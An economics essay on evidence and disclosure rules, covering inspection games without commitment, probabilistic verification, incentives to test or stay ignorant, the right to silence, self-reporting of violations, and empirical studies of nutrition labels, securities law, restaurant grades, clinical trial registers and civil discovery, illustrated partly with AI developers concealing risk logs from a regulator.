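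If no risky developer concealed its log, the regulator would not search, and then they would all conceal. If they all concealed, a fifth of the developers claiming to have no log would be lying, and she would search every one. Neither situation can last, so both sides must randomize. Searching a developer saves the regulator 10 if it is hiding a log and nothing if it is not. If s is the share of concealers among developers that claim to have no log, she is willing to search some and not others only if

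10 × s = 0.4.

The share s is therefore 4 percent. If x is the share of risky developers that conceal, then 0.2x / (0.8 + 0.2x) = 0.04, which gives x = 1/6. For risky developers to be indifferent between concealing and admitting, the regulator must search with probability 0.2, from the earlier formula.

The auditor searches as often as she would if she could commit, but one in six risky developers now hides its log, and most of these get a licence. Her payoff per application falls from 0.736 with commitment to 0.467 without it.

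| Situation | Share searched | Risky developers that conceal | Risky developers that get a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 40, search costs 0.4 | 20% | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| Fine of 90 | 10% | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Fine of 40, search costs 0.2 | 20% | 8.2% | 6.5% |
| Fine of 40, which the regulator keeps | 20% | 3.2% | 2.6% |

Raising the fine does not reduce concealment here, because it lets the regulator search less, so a larger share of concealers go undetected. Giving her more reason to search does reduce concealment, either by making searches cheaper or by letting her keep the fines, although a regulator funded by fines may be too eager to find violations.

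Khalil (1997), in *Auditing Without Commitment*, analyses a principal who also writes the contract with the agent. The contract has to give the agent a reason to comply and the principal a reason to audit, so she must trade efficiency against noncompliance. In Khalil's model, unlike in this game, she audits more often than she would if she could commit. *The Maximum Punishment Principle and Precision of Audits under Limited Commitment* (2015) adds that, without commitment, the largest possible penalty and a perfectly accurate audit are not necessarily best, because smaller penalties and less accurate audits can make the principal more willing to audit.

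The simplest remedy is for the inspector to announce a search rate and commit to it, which Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call leadership in *Inspection games*. If she cannot commit herself, she may be able to delegate the job. *Delegation as Commitment* (Melumad and Mookherjee, 1989) shows that a government can achieve the full-commitment result for income tax by delegating audit policy to a manager whose pay depends only on public aggregate figures. The government could not achieve this result by committing to the same figures itself. In *Mediated audits* (Pollrich, 2017), the agent reports to a mediator, who chooses a contract at random. The principal sees the contract but not the report, so she decides whether to audit without knowing everything the agent said.

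### Tests that can be wrong

Ball and Kattwinkel (2025) provide a general model of imperfect checks in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*. The agent reports his type, the principal chooses a pass-fail test, and the agent either tries to pass or fails on purpose. The principal sees only the result. An agent of type θ who tries to pass test τ succeeds with probability π(τ|θ).

Some tests are useless because developers can fail them on purpose. Only risky developers can pass a test that requests the log in version B, and they would fail it deliberately. A search is more useful because developers pass when it finds nothing, so safe developers always pass and risky ones pass only when the search misses the log.

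Ball and Kattwinkel define the authentication rate α(θ′|θ) as the probability that type θ succeeds in passing for type θ′. This depends on which test the principal gives to agents who claim to be θ′, so they ask when one test is best for the purpose. They call test τ more θ-discerning than test ψ if there are probabilities k₁ ≥ k₀ such that

π(τ|θ)k₁ + (1 − π(τ|θ))k₀ = π(ψ|θ), and

π(τ|θ′)k₁ + (1 − π(τ|θ′))k₀ ≤ π(ψ|θ′) for every other type θ′.

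The principal can then replace ψ with τ. If the agent passes τ, then with probability k₁ she treats him as having passed ψ, and if he fails τ, she does so with probability k₀. Type θ does as well as before, and no other type finds it easier to imitate him.

For example, suppose that safe developers pass a thorough search 90 percent of the time and risky ones 30 percent, while safe developers pass a careless search 60 percent of the time and risky ones 30 percent. The thorough search is more discerning for safe developers. If the regulator accepts a randomly chosen two-thirds of its passes, safe developers still pass 60 percent of the time, as they do under the careless search, but risky ones pass only 20 percent of the time. A gentle search might instead pass every safe developer and 60 percent of risky ones. Neither the gentle search nor the thorough one can replace the other, because the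 gentle search never fails a safe developer and the thorough one catches more risky ones. The choice between them depends on what the regulator wants to achieve.

If every type has a most discerning test, meaning one that is more discerning for that type than any other available test, the principal loses nothing by always using it. A single authentication rate then describes everything she can verify. When honest agents always pass, a given rate α can arise in this way exactly if

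α(θ₃|θ₂) × α(θ₂|θ₁) ≤ α(θ₃|θ₁) for all types θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃.

For instance, if applicants can overstate their grade by one with probability 1/2, they must be able to overstate it by two with probability at least 1/4. When every α is 0 or 1, this requirement is Green and Laffont's nested range condition, which the grant example violates. The framework also covers documents, because a request for an item is a test that an agent can pass only if he has the item. Under normality, a type's full evidence corresponds to its most discerning test.

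Even a weak test can be useful to a principal who cannot impose fines. Ball and Kattwinkel consider a seller who can imperfectly verify how much a buyer values a good. Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the good costs nothing to make, and a buyer who understates his value by g escapes detection with probability e^(−2g), so an understatement of 0.35 succeeds about half the time. A buyer who is caught does not get the good. Without verification, the seller would charge everyone 0.5. With verification, Ball and Kattwinkel's formula gives prices that rise with the buyer's value from 0.36 to 0.64, and 64 percent of buyers get the good, up from 50 percent.

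### Records that a search cannot find

The model treats the accuracy of each test as fixed, but a developer that expects a search can try to delete its logs beforehand. Suppose that the fine is 40, the regulator searches 40 percent of developers, and searches find half of existing logs. Then p is 0.2, which is just high enough. If developers try to delete their logs and succeed half the time, p falls to 0.1, and the regulator has to search 80 percent of developers to bring it back to 0.2. If they succeed more than 60 percent of the time, even searching every developer is not enough.

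If deletion always works and leaves no trace, p is zero and the fine has no effect. A risky developer will delete its log whenever doing so costs less than 10, the value of the licence. The regulator can restore p only if she can detect the deletion, for instance from a gap in a numbered register, and punish it as she would a hidden log.

The timing of searches matters too, because a developer that knows the date can clean up beforehand. *Audit Evasion* models an agent who alone observes when a problem occurs and can work to make audits less likely to uncover it. The principal should audit at random unless the agent has little ability to evade audits.

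Forgery matters when the regulator requires proof of safety. Silence is enough to pass for safe in version B, but if she insists on a clean register, a risky developer may fabricate one. Let p now be the probability that she exposes the forgery, and let k be the cost of making it. Forging does not pay if

p ≥ (10 − k) / (10 + F).

With a fine of 40 and a forgery that costs 4, p needs to be only 0.12, because the cost of forging also deters. In one of Ball and Kattwinkel's examples, the principal's system fails with probability ε to detect that an agent has presented the wrong evidence. A regulator that uses such a system to check a share a of registers exposes a forgery with probability a × (1 − ε).

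Most theories of evidence treat forgery as either free or impossible. In *Score-based mechanisms*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024) allow any cost in between and give the example of families who use false addresses to get a child into a better school. They find that the best rule may tolerate or even request falsified scores, much as the funder in the grant example did better by letting adequate applicants call themselves strong. They also cite Lacker and Weinberg's result that contracts that lead to some falsification can outperform the best contract that prevents it.

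If nobody wrote the log, p is zero no matter how often or how well the regulator searches. A developer without a log can therefore claim to be safe without risk of being caught. Averaging p across developers would hide this, because each developer knows whether it has a log. Suppose a share n of risky developers know they are risky but have no record of it, and the threat of a search deters all the others from concealing. The regulator's payoff before search costs is then 0.8 − 2n, which falls to zero when n reaches 40 percent. Larger fines would not raise this payoff, because the developers without records have nothing for her to find.

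## Can compulsion leave the principal knowing less?

Some risky developers have no log because they never ran the test that would have produced one. A regulator who demands every result may encourage developers not to test, because a developer that tests might get a bad result and have to hand it over, while one that does not test can truthfully say it has nothing to disclose.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that a seller who must disclose any test result may prefer not to test, while a seller who is free to hide results will test and disclose. Testing is free in their model, but a small cost makes the reasoning easier to follow.

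Suppose that a product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that buyers pay the quality they expect. The seller does not know the quality but can learn it from a test that costs 0.1. Buyers cannot see whether he has tested. If a perfectly enforced mandate requires him to disclose any test result, buyers know that a silent seller has not tested, so they pay him 0.5. If he tests, he gets a price equal to the true quality, which is also 0.5 on average, but he has paid 0.1 for the test. He therefore does not test, and buyers learn nothing about the quality.

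Without the mandate, let P be the price after silence. A seller who tests can disclose any quality x above P and hide anything lower, so testing raises his expected price by

E[max(x, P)] − P = (1 − P)²/2.

Silent sellers either have not tested, in which case their products are worth 0.5 on average, or are hiding bad results. P therefore cannot exceed 0.5, and the gain from testing is at least 0.125. The test costs less than that, so every seller tests. Buyers then know that a silent seller is hiding a result, and disclosure unravels until every result is public.

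Sellers are worse off when they are free to hide results. The average price is 0.5 under either rule, but without the mandate they also pay 0.1 for the test. A seller would like to skip the test and tell buyers that he has not tested, but a seller with a bad result would say the same. The mandate helps sellers by making this claim believable. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, consider whether an independent auditor could certify a firm's ignorance instead. They assume not, because a private auditor cannot discover what the firm knows, whereas a government can compel testimony under oath.

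Under voluntary disclosure, a more expensive test can lead to either nobody or everybody testing. Suppose the test costs 0.2. If buyers expect nobody to test, they pay 0.5 after silence, so testing gains a seller only 0.125, which is less than the test costs. If buyers expect everybody to test, they pay nothing after silence, so testing gains a seller 0.5, which is more than it costs.

A mandate can discourage testing even if it is poorly enforced. Suppose an inspector discovers a hidden result before the sale with probability q, and the seller pays no fine. If buyers expect nobody to test, the gain from testing is 0.125 × (1 − q), which is less than 0.1 once q exceeds 0.2. An inspector who finds just over a fifth of hidden results can therefore stop all testing. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, find the same trade-off in their model,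 where stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also makes firms search less for information.

### What the information is worth

In this example, the test only changes how much each seller gets, so the 0.1 is wasted and the mandate is the better rule. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) distinguishes such "mere foreknowledge" from information that can raise the value of what is for sale.

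Matthews and Postlewaite show that consumers may even prefer not to know a product's quality. Suppose a drug may or may not work, and patients enjoy money more when they are well. If everyone knows which drugs work, those drugs cost more, so patients have less money left when they would enjoy it most. If firms make production decisions before the information arrives, and income effects are negligible, consumers and firms both prefer ignorance in cases like this. Under the same conditions, both prefer information if money is worth more to people whose purchase turned out badly.

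Now suppose a buyer who knows the quality can use the product better, which adds v to its value on average. Under the mandate, a tested product sells for 0.5 + v on average and an untested one for 0.5. The seller tests if v is at least 0.1, which is exactly when the test is worth its cost. Without the mandate, he tests even if v is zero. This agrees with Shavell's conclusions that voluntary disclosure makes people too eager to acquire information and that sellers should have to disclose what they know.

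Shavell reaches a different conclusion for buyers, who may need the freedom to stay silent. For example, an oil company might survey land before making an offer. If it had to tell the owner what it found, the owner would raise the price, and the company might not pay for the survey.

The case for making sellers disclose assumes that the seller receives all of v. Polinsky and Shavell study firms that sell to many consumers at one price and so usually receive only part of it. Suppose a product costs nothing to make, and 1,000 consumers value it at amounts spread evenly between $0 and $10. It causes each user harm worth either $0 or $4, with equal probability, and the firm can find out which by testing.

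If nobody knows the harm, consumers expect $2 of harm, and the firm earns the most, $1,600, by charging $4 and selling to 400 of them. If everybody knows the harm, the firm earns $2,500 from a harmless product and $900 from a harmful one, or $1,700 on average. Consumers also gain $50 on average, because they buy more of the harmless product and less of the harmful one. The information is therefore worth $150 to society but only $100 to a firm that has to disclose it.

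A firm that can hide a bad result gains much more from testing, because it risks nothing. Even if consumers expected only $2 of harm from a silent firm's product, testing would raise the firm's profit by $900 half the time, for an average gain of $450.

| Cost of the test | Mandatory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | firm tests, society gains $100 | firm tests, society gains $100 |
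| $120 | firm does not test | firm tests, society gains $30 |
| $300 | firm does not test | firm tests, society loses $150 |

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, testing costs differ between firms, so some firms remain untested even under voluntary disclosure. As in Dye's model, consumers cannot tell untested firms from firms hiding bad results, so they buy too little from the untested firms and may buy too much from those hiding results. Polinsky and Shavell find that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better overall.

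Whether disclosure is compelled or voluntary stops mattering if firms must compensate consumers for all harm, whoever is at fault. Consumers then have no reason to care about the risk, and the price reflects what the firm knows. If consumers can reduce the harm themselves, for instance by taking a drug with meals, a firm that pays for the harm may want to disclose even bad news.

Sellers often have some idea what a test will show. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) gives the example of a homeowner who suspects there is water under her house. A survey would show whether there is, and a buyer who knew about the water could repair the foundations, so surveys are most useful for the houses most likely to have water. But under a mandate, owners who expect good news commission surveys to distinguish themselves from the others, while owners who expect bad news avoid finding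 out. Under voluntary disclosure, more owners commission surveys, but they hide the bad results, which are the ones that would tell buyers to make repairs.

Bar-Gill and Porat suggest requiring disclosure only after the sale. The price is already fixed by then, so owners have less to fear from a survey, and the buyer can still make repairs. This can work better than either of the usual rules, provided the law does not let the parties agree to cancel the sale if bad news emerges. Bar-Gill and Porat also point out that a right to hide results is useless if the seller must answer truthfully when a buyer asks about them, so voluntary disclosure requires legal permission to lie when asked.

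### Duties to test

A duty to test removes the option of staying ignorant. When the test costs $120, a mandate to disclose alone leads to no testing, and adding a duty to test brings society the $30 gain. Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could perfectly control which firms gather information, it should always require them to disclose what they learn.

However, regulators rarely know what a test costs each firm. If it costs $120 for half of firms and $300 for the rest, requiring every firm to test costs an average of $210 per firm, for information worth $150. Regulators also have to specify the test. Polinsky and Shavell cite American rules that require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. Mattress manufacturers must test resistance to 30 minutes of flame but not the toxicity of the smoke. A manufacturer that would have to disclose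 the results of a smoke test may still prefer not to run one.

When the facts change over time, the regulator also has to decide when to ask for another test. Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez find that if she could ignore the agent's incentives, her requests would not depend on earlier results. But an agent can also test when nobody has asked and report only good news. Under the best schedule, she counters this by being more likely to request evidence after results that favour the agent. The liver transplant rules follow this pattern, since the patients with the highest priority must be recertified most often. There may also be medical reasons, since very ill patients can deteriorate quickly.

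### Choosing what not to learn

Sellers in the first example test voluntarily only because buyers cannot see whether they have tested. If buyers could see that a seller had not tested, they would pay that seller 0.5, and no seller would test. Letting buyers monitor sellers' laboratories would therefore have the same effect as the mandate.

Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022), in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, reach a similar conclusion about a sender who chooses how much to learn and can pay a third party to certify what she finds. Being able to watch her gather evidence never helps the receiver and often hurts, because a sender who is watched can commit to learning nothing. The receiver can also benefit if certification costs the sender a little, because when it is free, she gathers no evidence and has her ignorance certified.

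An agent may also choose a test that answers only part of the question. Escudé studies a sender who learns in secret and can prove some of what she finds. If she can prove something good enough to improve on the receiver's initial decision, she reveals everything she has learned, so her influence comes from choosing what not to learn.

In the developer example, where 80 percent of systems are safe, the regulator gains 1 by approving a safe system and loses 10 by approving a risky one, so she approves only if she is at least 10/11 sure of safety. Suppose developers do not know whether their own systems are safe and must truthfully report whatever they find, but can choose their tests. The best test for them passes every safe system and 40 percent of risky ones. Out of 100 systems, 80 safe ones and 8 risky ones pass. A system that passes is then safe with probability 80/88 = 10/11, just enough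 for the regulator to approve it. Her expected payoff is zero, the same as if she refused every system.

The receiver would do better if developers could prove only that a system is certainly safe. An inconclusive test would then be useless to them, so they would run one that shows for certain whether the system is safe, and her payoff would be 0.8. Escudé shows that in all the best arrangements for the receiver, the sender can prove the best possible news and nothing else. A duty to report every finding is less useful to her because it makes inconclusive findings credible.

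Raising the standard of proof also helps in DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz's *Test Design*. In their model, sellers who choose their own tests are likely to use simple pass-fail certification. A planner could give buyers better information and reduce wasteful spending on tests by requiring more for a pass.

Agents can benefit from controlling their own evidence, although the sellers in the first example were worse off for it. Pram (2017), in *Hard Evidence and Welfare in Adverse Selection Environments*, imagines a cinema that charges $10 because most of its customers will pay at least $10. Students will pay only $8 or $9, so they stay away. If students can get identity cards, the cinema can offer them tickets for $8 while everyone else still pays $10. Students gain because the card proves that they are students without revealing whether they would pay $8 or $9.

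### The right to silence

In most of these models, agents can hide evidence but cannot lie about it. A suspect under police questioning can lie, which changes the effect of pressure to speak. Jeremy Bentham argued that only the guilty benefit from a right to silence, because innocent suspects want to speak. Seidmann and Stein (2000), in *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent*, agree that innocent suspects speak, but argue that the right helps the innocent by giving guilty suspects an alternative to lying.

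Suppose the police question 1,000 suspects, of whom 850 are guilty. Of the 150 innocent suspects, 120 can back up their accounts. Investigators expose 60 percent of false accounts, and the court convicts anyone it thinks is at least 90 percent likely to be guilty. If the court treats silence as proof of guilt, guilty suspects have nothing to lose by lying. The court then hears 340 unexposed lies and 30 unsupported true accounts, and it cannot tell them apart. Since 92 percent of these suspects are guilty, it convicts them all, including the 30 who are innocent.

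Now suppose that the court may not hold silence against a suspect, and that other evidence is enough to convict half of the guilty suspects who stay silent. A guilty suspect will stay silent and face a 50 percent chance of conviction rather than lie and face a 60 percent chance that investigators will expose the lie. Only innocent suspects then offer accounts, so the court can believe them. The right to silence saves 30 innocent people from conviction but lets 425 guilty ones go free, or about 14 for each innocent person. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the real numbers and on how much worse it is to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one.

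This works only if the court ignores what silence reveals. Every silent suspect in the example is guilty, but if the court acted on this, guilty suspects would go back to lying. The court's commitment to ignore silence is therefore valuable. Hart and colleagues concluded that commitment adds nothing and that the law should allow adverse inferences, but agents in their model cannot tell lies that pass for the truth.

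Critics replied that most suspects talk to the police anyway. Estimates of the share who invoke the right range from about 10 to 21 percent. If 100 guilty suspects in the example stayed silent and the rest lied, 91 percent of the accounts that nobody had disproved or corroborated would still be false, and the court would still convict. If 210 stayed silent, the share of false accounts would fall just below 90 percent, and the court would acquit. Critics have also questioned whether jurors know enough about suspects' behaviour to adjust their trust in this way.

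Seidmann (2005), in *The Effects of a Right to Silence*, models suspects who do not know what witnesses have told the police. He finds that the right can reduce convictions of innocent suspects who tell the truth, and may lower the overall conviction rate without affecting how many suspects confess. He reports that the best available data fit his model but not competing ones. Other supporters of the right argue that it also helps innocent suspects directly, by giving them a safer alternative to speaking.

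Seidmann and Stein think their argument explains why the American right to silence covers only testimony, and why American law allows adverse inferences from silence outside criminal cases. A guilty suspect can invent a story but not a blood sample, so compelling him to give blood does not make innocent suspects less credible. For the same reason, their argument does little to support a company that wants to withhold its logs.

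### Firms that audit and report themselves

Regulators can also encourage disclosure by reducing penalties for firms that report their own violations. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) show in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* that this need not weaken deterrence. Suppose an agency examines each firm with probability 0.2 and fines violators 40, so a violation costs a firm 8 on average. Suppose also that 300 of 1,000 firms break the rule anyway. Without self-reporting, the agency examines 200 firms. If it offers a fine of 8, or slightly less, to violators who report themselves, all 300 come forward. It then examines only a fifth of the other 700 firms, or 140. Breaking the rule costs as much as before, so no more firms do it.

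The agency still has to examine firms that report nothing, because paying 8 is attractive only if staying silent risks a fine of 40. Firms that dislike risk also benefit from swapping an uncertain fine for a certain one. Kaplow and Shavell point to American laws that punish the failure to report a release of hazardous substances separately from the release itself. Federal sentencing guidelines also treat organisations more harshly if they do not report their offences.

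The offenders in this model know what they have done, but a large firm may have to audit itself to find out. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a firm has committed a violation it doesn't know about. If it does nothing, its expected fine is 0.3 × 8, or 2.4. An audit costs 0.5 and finds any violation, which the firm can then repair for 3. After the repair, the audit report is the only evidence left.

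| Rule for the audit report | Expected cost of auditing | Does the firm audit? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who find it can use it as evidence | 0.5 + 0.3 × (3 + 8) = 3.8 | no |
| Firm must submit it and pay 40 | 0.5 + 0.3 × (3 + 40) = 13.4 | no |
| Firm may submit it and pay 8 | 0.5 + 0.3 × (3 + 8) = 3.8 | no |
| Firm may submit it and pay 3 | 0.5 + 0.3 × (3 + 3) = 2.3 | yes |
| Nobody may use it as evidence | 0.5 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.4 | yes |

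The reduced fine of 8 is low enough that a firm will report a violation it knows of, but not low enough that a firm will look for one. A fine of 3 achieves both but weakens deterrence, because firms that knowingly break the rule can also report themselves and pay 3 instead of facing an expected fine of 8. The regulator could limit the lower fine to violations found through an audit, but she would then have to judge what the firm already knew.

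The last rule in the table is an audit privilege, which keeps a firm's own audits out of evidence. It leads the firm to find and repair the violation, but the regulator never learns of it. The privilege also doesn't encourage repairs that cost more than 8, because the firm does better to leave those violations in place and risk an inspection.

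## What happened where disclosure was compelled?

Lawmakers have compelled disclosure in many markets, so researchers can check some of these predictions against what happened, but it is hard to know what would have happened without the rules. *The Economics of Disclosure and Financial Reporting Regulation* (Leuz and Wysocki, 2015) surveys research on corporate reporting rules and concludes that evidence of cause and effect was still fairly rare. A new rule often binds all comparable firms at once, which leaves no unaffected group to compare them with. Researchers also have difficulty separating the quality of a firm's reporting from the state of its business. Most studies therefore link a new rule directly to its economic consequences without showing that disclosure changed.

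Studies of firms that disclose voluntarily can suggest what tends to follow disclosure, but Leuz and Wysocki point out that such studies do not directly address the effects of regulation. A firm that chose to disclose may differ in many ways from one that had to be forced.

### Labels and company accounts

Until the 1990s, American food companies could mostly choose whether to print nutrition information. The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act then required it on most foods. Companies had to create evidence as well as disclose it, because those that had never measured the fat in their products now had to. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) studied sales of salad dressing using labels and supermarket scanner data from before and after the change.

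Before the Act, producers voluntarily labeled every low-fat dressing but left most of the higher-fat ones unlabeled, so unraveling stopped well short of the highest-fat products. Once labels were compulsory, sales of the highest-fat dressings fell significantly.

Sales of the fattiest dressings could have fallen even if shoppers had interpreted the missing labels correctly. Suppose that two unlabelled dressings contain 12 and 18 grams of fat per serving, and that shoppers correctly estimate the average at 15. When the labels appear, the fattier dressing loses customers and the other gains them. If shoppers had naively assumed 10 grams, both would lose customers. The fattiest products lose sales in either case, so a test for naivety has to look at the less fatty products that were also unlabelled. The Act also covered the whole country, so Mathios had no unregulated market in which to measure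 how much tastes were changing anyway.

Securities law allows a better comparison. Companies listed on American stock exchanges had been required to publish accounts and other information since 1934. In 1964, Congress extended these requirements to large companies whose shares traded "over the counter", meaning through dealers instead of on an exchange. The listed companies could serve as a control group because the requirements already applied to them.

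Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, found that the shares of the most affected companies rose about 3.5 percent more than expected in the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply. From the time the law was first proposed until it took effect, these shares had an estimated abnormal gain of 11.5 to 22.1 percent compared with similar listed companies.

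The basic disclosure models do not predict such a gain. In them, investors pay the right price on average whether or not anyone discloses, so a mandate raises some share prices and lowers others. An average rise suggests that the law changed how managers behaved or how much investors trusted them. Greenstone and colleagues favour the explanation that managers under scrutiny focused more on shareholders' interests, though they cannot tell how much of the gain came at the expense of company insiders.

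If investors valued disclosure this much, it is odd that companies had not volunteered it. One possible reason is that disclosure would have restrained the managers who decided whether to disclose. Another is that a company can publish accounts in a good year but cannot easily commit to doing so in a bad one, and a legal duty provides that commitment.

### Grades in restaurant windows

Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998. Health inspectors search for the evidence behind each grade, and under the rule owners can no longer choose whether customers see the result. The searches are expensive, and the county carried out about 75,000 inspections in 2003.

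In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie reported that restaurant inspection scores had risen, customers had become more sensitive to hygiene, and fewer people had gone to hospital with foodborne illness. The last finding made restaurant grades the standard example of a disclosure rule that works. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have since adopted grading.

*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined the hospital finding. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999, and foodborne illnesses with other digestive disorders, which restaurant grades should not affect. In 1998, admissions for foodborne illness fell by 13.3 percent in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2 percent elsewhere. Using their full model, Jin and Leslie estimated that grading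 reduced these admissions by about 20 percent.

The original design also seemed to compare compelled with voluntary disclosure. The county's rule applied directly only outside its 88 cities. Within a city, restaurants could choose whether to display the card until the city passed its own ordinance. Jin and Leslie estimated almost the same effect under both arrangements, as one would expect if customers treated a missing card as a bad sign. But most of the large cities passed ordinances within a year, so, as Ho and colleagues point out, comparing voluntary with mandatory disclosure in these data largely means comparing 1998 with 1999.

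The bigger problem was an outbreak of salmonella, the infection behind 61 percent of the foodborne admissions in the original data. The outbreak, which investigators traced mainly to one large egg ranch, struck Southern California several years before restaurant grading began and was fading by then. Ho and colleagues collected older hospital records and the illness reports that doctors and laboratories must file. In these records, illness in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants, followed much the same course as in Los Angeles.

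| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then ran Jin and Leslie's model as if the other Southern Californian counties had introduced grades in 1998, although none had. The model still produced an "effect" as large as the one for Los Angeles. They also found that the model forced foodborne and other digestive illnesses to follow a common trend in the comparison counties, even though one was falling and the other rising. When they removed that restriction and used the southern counties as the control group, the estimated effect of grading was close to zero.

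In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) confirmed that the decline in Los Angeles is pronounced compared with central and northern California but insignificant compared with the rest of the south. They defended their conclusion and suggested that the Los Angeles rule might explain the southern pattern, for instance by affecting restaurants across the region. *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (Handan-Nader and Ho, 2019) examines the implication, an immediate 20 percent fall across all of Southern California. Ho and colleagues had already tested for regional spillovers and found none, and San Diego is 120 miles from Los Angeles. The outbreak is the simpler explanation, so the hospital data give little support to the claim that the grades prevented illness.

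Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and customer demand, but higher scores are ambiguous. The share of Los Angeles restaurants with an A rose from 58 percent when the programme began to 83 percent in 2003, which could reflect cleaner kitchens, more generous inspectors or both. Ho's earlier paper, *Fudging the Nudge*, examined over 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and criticised how officials designed and ran grading systems. In New York, inspectors differed so much that the grades were unreliable, and grading distorted how the city used its enforcement resources.

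In 2011, Maricopa County in Arizona let restaurants choose whether to post their inspection grades. Every inspection there produces a result, and customers can know this, so a restaurant cannot plausibly stay silent on the grounds that it has no result to disclose. Yet Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Incomplete Disclosure*, found that only 58 percent of inspections led to a posted grade. Restaurants with worse results disclosed less often, as theory predicts, but among those with an A, the cleanest were less likely to disclose than the rest. Bederson and colleagues explain this as countersignalling, in which a restaurant with an excellent reputation stays silent to show that it does not need the grade card. If so, customers cannot safely infer a bad result from a missing card.

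### Clinical trials and fines that nobody pays

A drug company that hides a failed trial resembles the silent seller in Dye's model, provided that outsiders do not know the trial took place. A 2007 American law requires the sponsors of most drug and device trials, apart from the earliest safety trials, to enter each trial in a public register within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. They must generally also post a summary of the results within a year of completion. Sponsors therefore have to create evidence of the trial before anyone knows how it will turn out. Once the trial is registered, outsiders know that results should exist, and the law compels the sponsor to produce them.

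DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results for 64 percent of them, and for 41 percent by the deadline. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the Food and Drug Administration, which enforces it, had not imposed any. Dye's seller withholds when qβ is below 1, where q is the chance of detection and β is the damages multiplier. Anyone with access to the register can see that a result is missing, so q is practically 1, but β was zero because no sponsor had been fined.

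Some sponsors probably failed to report for reasons other than hiding bad results. Companies were much more likely to comply than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, although companies usually have more money at stake in a failed drug. Large sponsors also complied more often than small ones. This suggests that many of the missing results come from researchers who lack the staff to file them or see no reason to. Even a fine that was small compared with the value of a drug might persuade them to file.

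Registration may have had an effect of its own, because it fixes a trial's main outcome in advance. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. They found a significant benefit on the main outcome in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, but in only 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome beforehand.

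Without registration, a researcher whose treatment lowers blood pressure but does not reduce deaths can present blood pressure as the main result. This is the problem of an agent who chooses which of several facts to show, and registering the main outcome before the results are known solves it. But the comparison is only between earlier and later trials, and better existing treatments could also have made it harder for new ones to show a benefit.

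### Opponents who can demand documents

Civil discovery is the clearest working example of ordered production, because the opposing party chooses which documents to request and has a strong reason to ask for the most damaging ones. Bull and Watson doubted that such orders could work in general, because a court cannot tell whether a party is refusing to produce a document or has none to produce. Lawyers reduce this difficulty by questioning witnesses under oath about which records exist and who keeps them. If a party loses or destroys electronic records, an American federal court can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable to that party, but only if it finds that the party intended to keep them from its opponent.

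Economists have mostly asked whether discovery helps the parties to settle. Shavell (1989), in *Sharing of Information Prior to Settlement or Litigation*, modelled plaintiffs who know what a court would award them and can choose whether to show this to the defendant before he makes an offer. In his model, only plaintiffs with strong claims disclose. If all plaintiffs can prove how strong their claims are, every case settles even without discovery. Trials happen because some plaintiffs with strong claims cannot prove their strength before trial.

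A small example shows what a right to discovery adds. Suppose 100 plaintiffs have claims spread evenly in value between 0 and 100, and half of them can prove the value before trial. A trial costs the plaintiff 10 and the defendant 30. The defendant makes one offer, and the plaintiff accepts or goes to court. Suppose also that a plaintiff who proves her claim receives an offer slightly better than a trial.

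Without discovery, the defendant's best offer to silent plaintiffs is 10. Those with claims of up to 20 accept it, since a trial would leave them with 10 or less. Plaintiffs who can prove higher claims do so and settle. The 40 plaintiffs with claims above 20 and no proof go to trial.

With perfect discovery, the defendant learns the value of the weak claims that plaintiffs were hiding. The only plaintiffs who show nothing are now those who cannot prove anything, and their claims are worth more on average than when the group included plaintiffs hiding weak claims. He raises his offer to them to 30, and only the 30 plaintiffs with claims above 40 go to trial. Discovery helps the plaintiffs who have no documents, because the others can no longer pass for them. If nobody could prove anything before trial, 60 plaintiffs would go to trial.

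The example assumes that a plaintiff gains a little by disclosing. But a defendant who can make a final offer may keep everything that the two sides save by avoiding a trial, which leaves the plaintiff no reason to pay even a small cost to prepare her evidence. *An Analysis of Discovery Rules* (Sobel, 1989) shows that compulsory disclosure can make settlement more likely where the parties would not have disclosed voluntarily. Both models assume that the other side draws the right conclusion from silence, but many receivers failed to do so in the laboratory games of Jin, Luca and Martin.

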